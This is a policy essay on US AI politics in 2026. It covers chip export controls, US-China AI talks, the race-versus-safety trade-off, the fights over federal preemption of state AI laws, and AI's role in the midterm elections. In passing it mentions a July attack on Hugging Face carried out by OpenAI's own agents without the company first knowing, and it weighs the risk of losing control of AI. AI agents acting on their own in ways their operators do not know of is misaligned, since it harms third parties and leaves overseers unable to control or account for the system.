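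The White House helped write part of the AI Overwatch Act but had not endorsed any of the three bills by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 16 November the administration tightened export controls on its own, with a Commerce rule that requires licences for Chinese companies that rent advanced chips overseas or have foreign factories make them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips.

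Sponsoring these controls does not commit anyone to slowing down at home. Mast wants to win what he calls the "AI Arms Race". But controls that hold China back also make an American slowdown less risky, because they extend the lead that a slowdown would use up. Bannon's demands for binding limits on American companies and for cutting off chips and knowledge to China are therefore more compatible than they might seem.

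### What Beijing has agreed to

Xi's government confirmed in May that it would hold formal talks with Washington on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). At the September summit in Washington, the two sides set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. China's state news agency said Xi had also called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*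 (2026).

Beijing will talk about AI and accept a principle about weapons, so it is no longer plausible to say that it will never cooperate. But neither government has agreed to train smaller models, delay a release or let inspectors in, and talking does not slow China down in the race. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel would also have been little use in the first days after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

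The Chinese side is suspicious too. Before the summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reports. Vance worries that China would use an American pause to get ahead, and his counterparts in Beijing could easily worry that the United States would do the same during a Chinese pause. These suspicions are a reason to want verification, but nobody has agreed to any so far.

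The Chip Security Act might supply a small part of the verification an agreement would need. Nvidia, whose industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, announced on 30 November that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that locates its processors for government audits. Location data would help inspectors check an agreement, but they would also need to know what the chips were computing. The software would not cover Huawei's chips, so verification gets harder as China relies more on its own.

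### Being first with a system nobody controls

The race argument is weakest when the risk is loss of control. A lead is valuable because the leader can use what it has built, but a country that loses control of a system cannot use it, and its own people may be the first victims. Being at the frontier did not help OpenAI in July.

Defenders of the race can answer that AI systems are unlikely to escape their owners' control, so it matters a great deal who those owners are. They can also say that Americans would take more care than the Chinese. That may be true, but taking care requires time. If American companies use none of their lead for testing and containment, a system that escapes from them is no safer than one that escapes from a Chinese laboratory.

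Suppose, using invented figures, that racing makes a catastrophe 2 percentage points more likely than slowing down would, while slowing down makes a Chinese lead 20 points more likely. Slowing down is then the better choice if the catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as a Chinese lead. Most people would consider human extinction much worse than that. If slowing down reduced the risk by only a hundredth of a point, the catastrophe would have to be more than 2,000 times as bad, and the choice would be much less obvious. If a slowdown only let a less careful Chinese company build the same system, it might not reduce the risk at all.

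### How Republican voters weigh the race against safety

In a May 2026 poll, Politico asked people who voted for Trump in 2024 about this trade-off. Its article *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* reports that MAGA voters split 42% to 42% between making AI safe and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among Trump's other voters, 54% chose safe and well-regulated AI even if China then developed faster.

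If about six in ten Trump voters are MAGA supporters, the same share as among Republicans in ABC's October poll, then around 47% of Trump voters chose safety. That is a plurality, but far below the 73% of Republicans who put safety ahead of innovation in *Trump and AI*, whose question did not mention China. The two polls also differ in other ways, and in December 2025 Fox News found that most Republicans preferred careful development even when the alternative was staying ahead of countries such as China. Still, the gap between the first two polls suggests that China is Trump's best argument with his own voters.

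The argument that slowing down would hand China the lead is less persuasive to the wider public. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to suppose that strict regulation might cause America to lose its lead to China, and a majority still preferred strict regulation.

All these questions presuppose a trade-off between safety and the lead over China. A voter who thought America was a year ahead, or that China would sign a verifiable agreement, might want both.

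### What would change each side's mind

The race argument would be weakened most if China agreed to inspections of its largest data centres, because American officials could then see whether China had slowed down too. If a reliable comparison of the two countries' best models confirmed the one-year lead Trump claims, it would be hard to cite China alone as a reason to refuse a pause of a few months. The same would be true if the makers of an American system tried to shut it down and could not, because no country would gain by building such a system first.

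The case for America slowing down alone would weaken most if a Chinese laboratory matched the best American models on chips made in China, because export controls could then no longer provide the time that supporters of a slowdown hope to use for safety work. The case would also be much weaker if Beijing hid a serious incident instead of using the new channel, or if it refused every form of inspection while its companies kept training larger models. Supporters might still want a treaty in any of these situations.

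## Who won the fights over state AI laws

Republicans who fear losing the lead to China make the same argument against state AI laws. If fifty legislatures each write AI rules, they say, American companies will waste effort on compliance that their Chinese rivals don't face. They want federal preemption of state laws, and the party has fought over it since May 2025. The fights produced a recorded vote, an executive order and several failed bills, so they are better evidence of each side's strength than speeches or polls. Opponents of preemption have kept it out of every federal statute so far. The White House has had more success when it acted alone or pressured Republican state legislators.

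### What a moratorium would have done

The House version of Trump's 2025 tax bill contained a section that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. It covered only laws that specifically target AI, as R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) explains, so ordinary laws against fraud would still have applied. States could still have passed AI laws, but they would have had little reason to, since they could not have enforced them.

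Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the ban. Her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists some of the laws at risk, including Colorado's rules against discrimination by algorithms, New Hampshire's limits on how state agencies use AI, and laws that let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers from AI copies of their voices, may also have been at risk.

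None of her examples concerns catastrophic risk, because hardly any state laws addressed it in June 2025. California's governor had vetoed a bill on the subject the year before. New York's legislature had just passed one, the RAISE Act, but the governor did not sign it until December. California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in September. Both laws require the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Because they regulate AI models directly, the moratorium would have made them unenforceable until 2035, and Congress had written no federal rule to replace them.

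The industry has a fair complaint about the number of state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA's chief economist also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate is mostly a forecast of economic growth and depends on his own assumptions.

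### How the ten-year ban fell

The House passed the tax bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. On 3 June, Greene said she would have voted no had she known about the AI section. Her no vote would have defeated the bill. She promised to vote against it if it came back from the Senate with the section still in it. Johnson refused to remove the section because he considered it vital for national security, according to Caldwell (2025) in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

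In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas took charge of the provision. The tax bill could pass with 50 votes instead of the usual 60, but only if each part directly affected the budget. The Texas Tribune (2025) describes how Cruz met this test by making the ban a condition of federal funding. States would have to refrain from regulating AI to qualify for a new $500 million in a broadband programme known as BEAD. Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the ban, argued that the wording probably put the programme's full $42.5 billion at risk, which few states could have afforded to give up.

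Marsha Blackburn planned an amendment to remove the provision, then made a deal with Cruz instead. Axios (2025) reports that under the deal, the ban would have lasted five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so a company could have argued in court that a child-safety law cost it too much. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it.

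She was under pressure from the right by then. The conservative activist Mike Davis had urged viewers on Bannon's programme to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for Big Tech. Davis told the Associated Press that he also texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, while Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Cruz pressed the president to back the ban (*How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025). The Heritage Foundation and 17 Republican governors also opposed the ban.

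Early on 1 July, Cruz withdrew the deal, blaming outside interests for its collapse. He told the Senate that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He proposed to strike the whole provision by voice vote because he recognised that many colleagues would prefer not to go on record. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, and the Senate struck the provision by 99 to 1. Cruz voted with the majority, and Thom Tillis cast the only vote against.

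That margin greatly exaggerates the opposition. Once the deal fell through, a Republican gained nothing by voting to keep a provision its own sponsor had abandoned. Andrews counts four Republican senators, including Blackburn, who had spoken out against it from the start. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to strike, four Republicans made exactly the 51 votes needed. Without Blackburn, the count would have been 50 to 50 and the amendment would have failed. Other Republicans may have quietly opposed the provision, but by this count the outcome depended on very few senators.

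### How much of the vote was about catastrophe

Very little of the fight over state AI laws was about catastrophic risk. Cruz and Blackburn both spoke just before the vote, and neither mentioned it. Cruz named those who would be pleased with the result, among them Communist China, California's governor Gavin Newsom and groups that wanted "woke AI". Blackburn complained that Congress had failed to protect children, entertainers, broadcasters and authors, while the states had acted.

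The text of their compromise, in the Congressional Record on GovInfo, is better evidence than the speeches because it shows what Blackburn bargained for. She won exemptions for the harms she cared about, which protected general laws on such matters as child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice. The exemptions did not cover dangerous frontier models. The compromise barred "design", "performance" and "documentation" requirements aimed at AI, so a state could not have enforced a law that made developers write safety plans for those models.

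Blackburn (2025) later gave a similar explanation in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, which mentions copyright, copied voices and abuse images, and praises the states for testing solutions that Congress can later choose from. The Republican governors (2025) wrote to congressional leaders about protecting citizens from "the misuse of artificial intelligence". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, told AP that hostility to Big Tech had decided the outcome.

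Greene came closest to arguing from catastrophic risk. In her post defending states' rights, she wrote that "even the experts warn they have no idea what it may be capable of", the Washington Examiner reports. That could reflect a fear of losing control of AI, or just a reluctance to give up a power for ten years without knowing what will happen in the meantime.

Some of these Republicans may also have been more afraid than they let on, since politicians choose arguments that work. Joe Allen, Bannon's colleague, told the Daily Signal that states can "throw sand in the gears" of harmful AI and should be used as much as possible to impede the companies. He sees federalism partly as a way to slow AI down. But there is little sign that many senators thought this way. The vote is also an unreliable measure of fear, because Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the ban, said in September 2026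 that the danger was not a hoax.

The senators were mostly concerned about children and country singers, but their vote also left California and New York free to enforce the laws they completed later that year, which were the first in the United States on catastrophic AI risk.

### From the defence bill to the December order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws, circulating new language for the annual defence bill (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Hawley, Greene and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas objected. Trump, who had not clearly supported the June attempt, openly supported this one, but the final bill left preemption out.

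Trump then acted on his own with an order on 11 December 2025, which told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their broadband money, the BEAD funds not needed for building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Five months earlier, Cruz had wanted Congress to attach a similar condition.

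An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Courts can if the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress can by passing a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, made this point within days of the order. In practice the order worked as a threat, since a state that passed an AI law now had to expect a lawsuit and might lose money.

The order also told Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to recommend to Congress a preemption law that would leave state child-safety laws alone. That was a sensible concession after the 99–1 vote, and the AI companies lost little by it on frontier models. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, reports that Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, still objected.

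### The White House framework and Blackburn's bill

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its recommended legislative framework, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Kratsios hoped to have a bill on Trump's desk by the end of the year. A week later, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*, Republicans were already divided over whether the bill should make platforms liable for harm to children, how it should protect artists and writers whose work trains AI models, and what it should do about data centres. Catastrophic risk was not among the main disagreements Axios described.

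Blackburn's rival TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she said Trump had asked her to introduce, would combine the single rulebook with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". She wanted Congress to settle the copyright dispute, while the White House preferred to leave it to the courts. She had never opposed preemption in principle. In July 2025 she said that Congress could not block state laws until it passed federal protections, and she was trying to meet that condition with her bill.

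Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes AI tools for children, told Mitchell everyone in Trump's coalition except the technology donors could rally behind Blackburn's bill. Blackburn said the big companies contacted her "every single day" to push back. By late November Congress had enacted neither her bill nor the framework.

### Utah: a letter to the majority leader

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and former Google sales manager, introduced a bill that bore much more directly on catastrophic risk than anything in the 2025 moratorium debate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes its terms. The bill used the same computing threshold as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents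 to a state office within 15 days. Those running a popular chatbot that minors could access would also have needed a child-protection plan. Employees who exposed problems would have gained a right to sue.

The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". About three weeks were left in the legislature's 45-day annual session. The bill died in the Senate. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia withdrew it, as sponsors often do when a bill has no prospect of a vote.

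Half of the bill's planning duties concerned children, a subject that Trump's own order had told his advisers to leave to the states. The White House could have asked Fiefia to drop the frontier-model rules and keep the rest, but by calling the bill "unfixable," officials signaled that they would not negotiate. Cullimore's colleagues might have let the bill die anyway, since many bills run out of time in a short session, but the timing of the letter makes it the most likely cause.

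The White House did not end Fiefia's political career. In June he beat a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027. But he told a panel in Washington on 1 December that states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He may regard his own bill as a stopgap until Congress acts.

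### Florida: a speaker who would not call a vote

DeSantis, a possible presidential candidate in 2028, proposed an AI bill of rights in December 2025. It was mainly about consumers and families, and little of it dealt with catastrophic risk. The bill would have required companies to tell people when they were talking to a machine, given parents more control over their children's use of chatbots, and banned the use of a person's name or likeness in AI products without consent.

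The Florida Senate passed the bill, but the Republican speaker of the state House, Daniel Perez, did not bring it to a vote. Perez argued, much as Trump did, that AI regulation was a job for the federal government. He had also been feuding with DeSantis for more than a year over the budget and immigration, so he had his own reasons to let one of the governor's priorities fail. Florida is weaker evidence of the president's influence than Utah, but it does show that Trump's position gave a Republican legislator a respectable reason to block a popular-sounding bill.

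### Does the pattern hold?

The populist right has blocked what the White House wanted in Congress, but the White House has prevailed in Utah and perhaps Florida. This is partly because a moratorium needed majorities in both chambers at a time when Republicans had few votes to spare, while a single majority leader or speaker could stop a state bill by letting it lapse.

The populists deserve only part of the credit for the victories in Congress, because Democrats supplied most of the votes. A handful of Republicans decided the outcome in July 2025, but the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could probably have kept preemption out of it without Republican help. Blocking a law is also much easier than passing one, as Hawley has found with his own testing bill.

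The president's power over the states also has limits. Colorado is the strongest example of his influence outside Utah. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". But Polis, a Democrat, had voiced doubts about the original law on the day he signed it, so he may have welcomed a reason to replace it. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order.

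These few cases suggest that White House pressure works best on Republican legislators, who have to worry about the president's opinion of them. If so, Trump has the least influence over the Democratic states whose rules he complains about most, and his pressure mainly affects Republican states, where his own voters live.

### Preemption in December 2026

The leading bill in Congress is now Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, written with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Their first draft, released on 4 June as the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Fiefia, who said in December that "three years is a lifetime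 in AI," signed a letter against the freeze with 202 other state lawmakers.

The version introduced on 23 July is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and enforce their general laws. Those three areas are the core of what states have done about catastrophic risk, so the bill would have overridden much of Fiefia's proposal while sparing the child-safety rules that Blackburn fought for. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would replace the state duties with federal ones.

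On 19 November Trahan announced that she would turn this clause into a "floor". If the federal law gave companies 30 days to report an incident, for example, a state could keep a 15-day deadline but not a 60-day one. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which CCIA and Trump want to end. Courts might also have to decide which of two quite different laws is more protective. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

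From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will be able to block a moratorium without Hawley or anyone else on the populist right, but they will need at least four Republican senators to get past a filibuster and pass a federal floor. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

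## Whether AI cost Republicans votes in 2026, and which worry counted

In a memo dated 6 November 2026, three days after the midterms, a conservative advocacy group called the Alliance for a Better Future claimed that AI policy had helped Democrats win Congress. If so, Republican lawmakers have a practical reason to break with Trump on AI, whatever they think about loss of control. The claim is probably true in a weak sense, because some people seem to have voted against Republicans over AI, mostly because of data centres. But far more voters were angry about prices, corruption and the war with Iran, and there is little sign that fear of losing control of AI changed many votes.

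### Who wrote the memo

The Alliance started in March 2026 and planned to spend at least eight figures that year on lobbying and advertising (Axios, *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*, 2026). Its chairman is Tim Estes, the maker of children's AI tools who praised Blackburn's bill. It wants federal and state child-safety rules for AI and opposes technology companies' efforts to remove state protections (Mitchell, *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*, 2026). Estes said that to win the race with China, America's AI "must be trustworthy and defend human dignity and freedom" (Alliance for Better Future, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*).

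It is unclear who funds the Alliance. Neither Axios nor Mitchell named a donor when they covered its launch. Gage lists it as a pro-AI ally of Leading the Future, the network funded by Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. That label is hard to believe, because the Alliance's chief executive said at the launch that it would fight companies seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty", and Mitchell names Leading the Future as an example of what the Alliance opposes.

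The memo supports a policy that the Alliance already wanted. Gage reports that the group had also just spent a total of about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates who all lost: Susan Collins in Maine, Mike Rogers in Michigan and Ashley Hinson in Iowa.

### What the exit poll can show

The best evidence for the memo's claim is NBC's exit poll of nearly 80,000 voters, in which 23% called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Both groups leaned Democratic.

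The research firm SSRS surveyed voters for a consortium that included NBC, the other big networks and AP. The sample was large enough that chance is not a serious problem, and AP gives a margin of error of 0.6 points for its full sample. Because the broadcasters shared a pollster, their separate reports do not independently confirm one another.

The question's wording is a bigger problem because it combined two subjects. A voter whose power bill had risen because of a data centre would have called "AI and data centres" crucial, and so would a voter who feared human extinction from AI. An engineer who wanted more data centres built could have given the same answer.

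The Democratic lean does not show that AI changed anyone's vote either. Democratic candidates had spent months attacking the AI industry while Trump defended it, so loyal Democrats had good reason to call the issue important. The memo's claim depends on voters who would have voted Republican if the party's AI policy had been different, and nobody can identify them from an interview about how they voted.

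Voters could also call several issues crucial. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026), AP's account of its Voter Poll, reports that more than half of voters called government corruption crucial and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living. So more than twice as many voters called corruption crucial as AI and data centres. The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* reports that nearly nine in ten called the cost of living crucial or major, compared with 56% for AI and data centres.

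### Prices, Iran and Trump

Boak and colleagues attribute the result mainly to inflation, which voters blamed on Trump's tariffs, his war in Iran and his broken promise to bring prices down. About two-thirds of voters said that his policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of them backed the Democratic House candidate. Voters who did both were therefore roughly 53% of the electorate, a national majority by themselves.

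The objection to the AI figures applies here too, since Democrats were always more likely to blame Trump for the economy. Better evidence comes from people who had voted for Trump and then deserted his party. Their top concern was the cost of living, and about 40% also cited immigration or Trump's personal conduct, according to Weekend Reading's *Midterms Debrief with G. Elliott Morris*. That makes it hard to argue that AI was a main cause of the defeat.

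Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the election was "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", and the polling fits that view much better.

Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, made a more modest claim in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). She said that AI and data centres were certainly a factor in how the party's message turned off voters, and that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to." China may still be Trump's best argument with his own supporters, but a party also needs other voters to win a general election.

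Even if Joynes is right, AI may have made no difference to who controls Congress. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and would have needed to lose 42 of them to fall short of a majority. They ended up with 56 Senate seats and would have needed to lose six, since Vance could break a 50–50 tie. AI would have had to tip all of those races to decide control of both chambers, and nobody has shown anything close to that. The claim that AI helped Democrats is much easier to defend.

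Leading Republicans did not name AI as the main reason for the party's 2026 results. Ted Cruz blamed the party's dismissal of the rising cost of living, according to *'Extinction-level event'* (Demissie, 2026), while JD Vance blamed the war with Iran.

### Data centres: the worry people voted on

Data centres were the one AI-related issue that many Americans could vote on directly. The Free Press Journal, citing Ballotpedia and CNBC, counts 41 local measures on restricting data centres in ten states, including 21 in Ohio. The measures were bans, temporary halts, limits on energy use or advisory votes. Voters went against the industry on 40 of the 41. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects.

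The total is uncertain because other trackers count differently. On election night, one tracker listed 33 restrictive measures as passed or leading, with about a dozen still to be counted. The 40 out of 41 figure also overstates support in a typical town, because people organise ballot measures where a project has already annoyed the neighbours.

The measures are also weak evidence about party choice. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they voted predominantly for Republican candidates. (In October a slight majority of MAGA Republicans had told ABC that they favoured building more data centres, but people often want such things built somewhere else.) CBS says that the opposition benefited Democrats, because most opponents of data centres voted Democratic. But most voters opposed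 data centres and Democrats won most votes, so the two groups would have overlapped heavily even if the issue had changed nobody's vote.

A Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters, also reported by The Free Press Journal, found the same gap between people's opinion on an issue and how much it counts when they decide how to vote. Voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

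Part of the worry about data centres is about the cost of living. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that Democrats who won in November 2025 had pushed companies to pay more for the energy their data centres use, as part of a campaign on affordability. Voters angry about a power bill may have named prices, data centres or both in the exit poll, so it could understate the votes Republicans lost over AI.

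### Jobs, children and loss of control

There is much less evidence about the other worries. Surveys by Data for Progress in September and October give a rough upper limit on the share of swing voters who cared most about AI taking jobs. *Post-Midterms Report Stresses Economic Populism Propelled Democrats to Victory* (Corbett, 2026) reports that 41% of swing voters said the economy, jobs and the cost of living mattered most to their vote, and that 76% of those people gave inflation or the cost of living as the main reason. That leaves about 10% of swing voters who put the economy first for some other reason, such as jobs, and only some of them can have been thinking of AI. Other swing voters could still have worried about AI taking jobs as a lesser issue.

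In a poll the Alliance released at its launch, 77% of voters preferred a candidate who protects minors to one who wants no restrictions on AI. We can learn very little about the midterms from this, because few candidates would say they want no restrictions. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won a Senate seat in South Carolina, campaigned on protecting children online and on phone-free schools, but she also attacked her opponent over data centres and had several other advantages.

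NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, raised loss of control in his victory speech. He attacked technology leaders who build bunkers while warning that their own creations could cause human extinction, but his voters may not have chosen him for that reason. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites a CNBC survey in which 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 63% would oppose a data centre within ten miles of home. Neither question measured how much the issue affected people's votes.

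No pollster seems to have asked Republican voters to rank their worries about data centres, jobs, children and loss of control over AI by how much each affected their vote. The closest is ABC's October poll, in which Republicans were more likely to see a high risk of large job losses than of human extinction. But the poll measured how likely these dangers seemed, and a Republican who thinks job losses are very likely might still choose a candidate based on immigration.

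### What the AI money bought

Political committees funded by people in the AI industry and by their critics spent heavily on both parties. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million by late September. A Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, the network Anthropic funds, spent more than $63 million by its own count.

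Those sums are much larger than the $72.3 million that Gage counts for all the AI committees together. Her figure covers only spending for or against candidates that the committees reported to the Federal Election Commission. It leaves out other spending by the networks, such as Leading the Future's $2 million in ads for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. Some groups can hide their donors altogether, including the Trump-aligned Innovation Council, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*.

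| Group | Who is behind it | Record in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Technology investors and OpenAI's president | 41 of 48 candidates elected, with two races uncalled | NDTV Profit |
| Public First | Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety rules | 10 of 17 candidates elected | NDTV Profit |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic strategists | All 6 of its targets lost | Gage |
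| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees and teachers' unions | All 5 of its targets lost | Gage |

Of the first two, Leading the Future's record looks better, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. In the three competitive general-election races it entered, it backed Republicans Darline Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and all three lost.

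Public First had hoped to find Republicans who shared its concerns. Gage lists four of its Republican candidates who lost House races (Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida) and calls Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the exception. Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom NDTV Profit includes among the candidates Public First supported, also won. She has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks, which makes hers one of the few victories with any link to catastrophic risk, though there is no sign that Utah voters chose her because of the bill.

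### Why the wave makes these records hard to read

Two races show how hard it is to separate the effect of AI money from the effect of party. In Florida's 25th district, the pro-industry network spent $310,000 in the primaries on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. The Anthropic-funded network spent nearly $857,000 on the Republican, Singer, and another $740,000 against one of Singer's primary rivals. Moskowitz won. In South Carolina, the industry backed the Republican, and she lost to the Democrat. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year, and a candidate's party predicted the result better than the source of the AI money did.

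The critics' perfect records have the same weakness. Jon Husted of Ohio was on both target lists, so the eleven defeats involve ten people, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing anyway (an invented figure) and their races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13). In a wave election, candidates of the same party tend to lose together, so all nine would lose more often than that.

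Data centres may have hurt Graham in South Carolina, but an inexperienced candidate could have lost without them in a very bad year for Republicans. Her defeat is the easiest to attribute to AI because Trump had carried the state by 18 points and Andrews called her "Data Center Darline". A super PAC linked to Leading the Future also put $4.8 million into the race in its final weeks, according to Miller and colleagues. But Trump had chosen Graham to fill her late brother's seat only that summer, and she struggled with questions on foreign policy. About six in ten voters in the race told the AP Voter Poll that she lacked the experience to be a senator.

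The advertising was a poor test of opinion on AI because much of it was about other subjects. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes ads from AI-funded committees that quoted Trump's praise of Maloy or applauded a Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* and found one ad promoting a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting a Republican "MAGA warrior". A voter could watch either ad without learning that AI was involved or that a donor feared losing control of it.

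Most of the money had also been spent before the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two largest networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to the summary in HR NEWS (2026). He wrote that the industry had "dramatically throttled back" once the public's hostility became clear. If so, its strategists thought open support from AI companies could hurt a candidate. Their caution is some evidence, because they study polls professionally, but it reflects only what they expected voters to do.

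A better test would compare Republicans in similar districts who took different positions on AI, to see whether those who supported stricter rules lost fewer votes. The committees' lists of candidates cannot supply that comparison, because a committee's backing does not always match a candidate's position. Donalds won in Florida with Leading the Future's help, after supporting state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose.

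### Which party voters trust on AI

A New York Times/Siena poll in September 2026 found that voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on AI. Other polls that autumn put Democrats ahead, but both results could be sound.

A small lead in a poll can result from sampling error. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people in which 45% choose Republicans and 42% choose Democrats (invented figures), the margin of error on the three-point lead is 1.96 × √((0.45 + 0.42 − 0.03²) ÷ 1,000), or about 5.8 points before weighting. The result is therefore compatible with a tie or a small Democratic lead.

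The answer also depends on whether pollsters let voters reject both parties. A Republican who dislikes Trump's AI policy will probably still name his own party if pressed to choose, but he can say "neither" if pollsters offer that option, as AP-NORC did in October. The AP Voter Poll found that roughly two in ten voters said "neither" on issues such as the economy and immigration, and a larger share said so on AI. Voters who distrusted both parties generally voted Democratic, so an even split should not reassure Republicans.

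People can also interpret "handling AI" differently. Someone who takes it to mean building the technology faster than China may name Republicans, while someone who thinks of restraining the companies may name Democrats, even if both would give the same answers about safety.

Opinion on AI may also have shifted toward Democrats. In November 2025 Weigel described worry about AI as widespread but "without an anchor in one party." Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together, says that trust on the issue was a "jump ball" at the start of the election cycle and that Trump has since given Democrats the lead, according to AP (2026). Flaherty's group works to make AI a Democratic issue, so he is not neutral. But the shift he describes is plausible, because voters who had not connected AI with either party in the summer heard the president call the danger a hoax in September, and then heard Democrats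 attack him and the industry until November.

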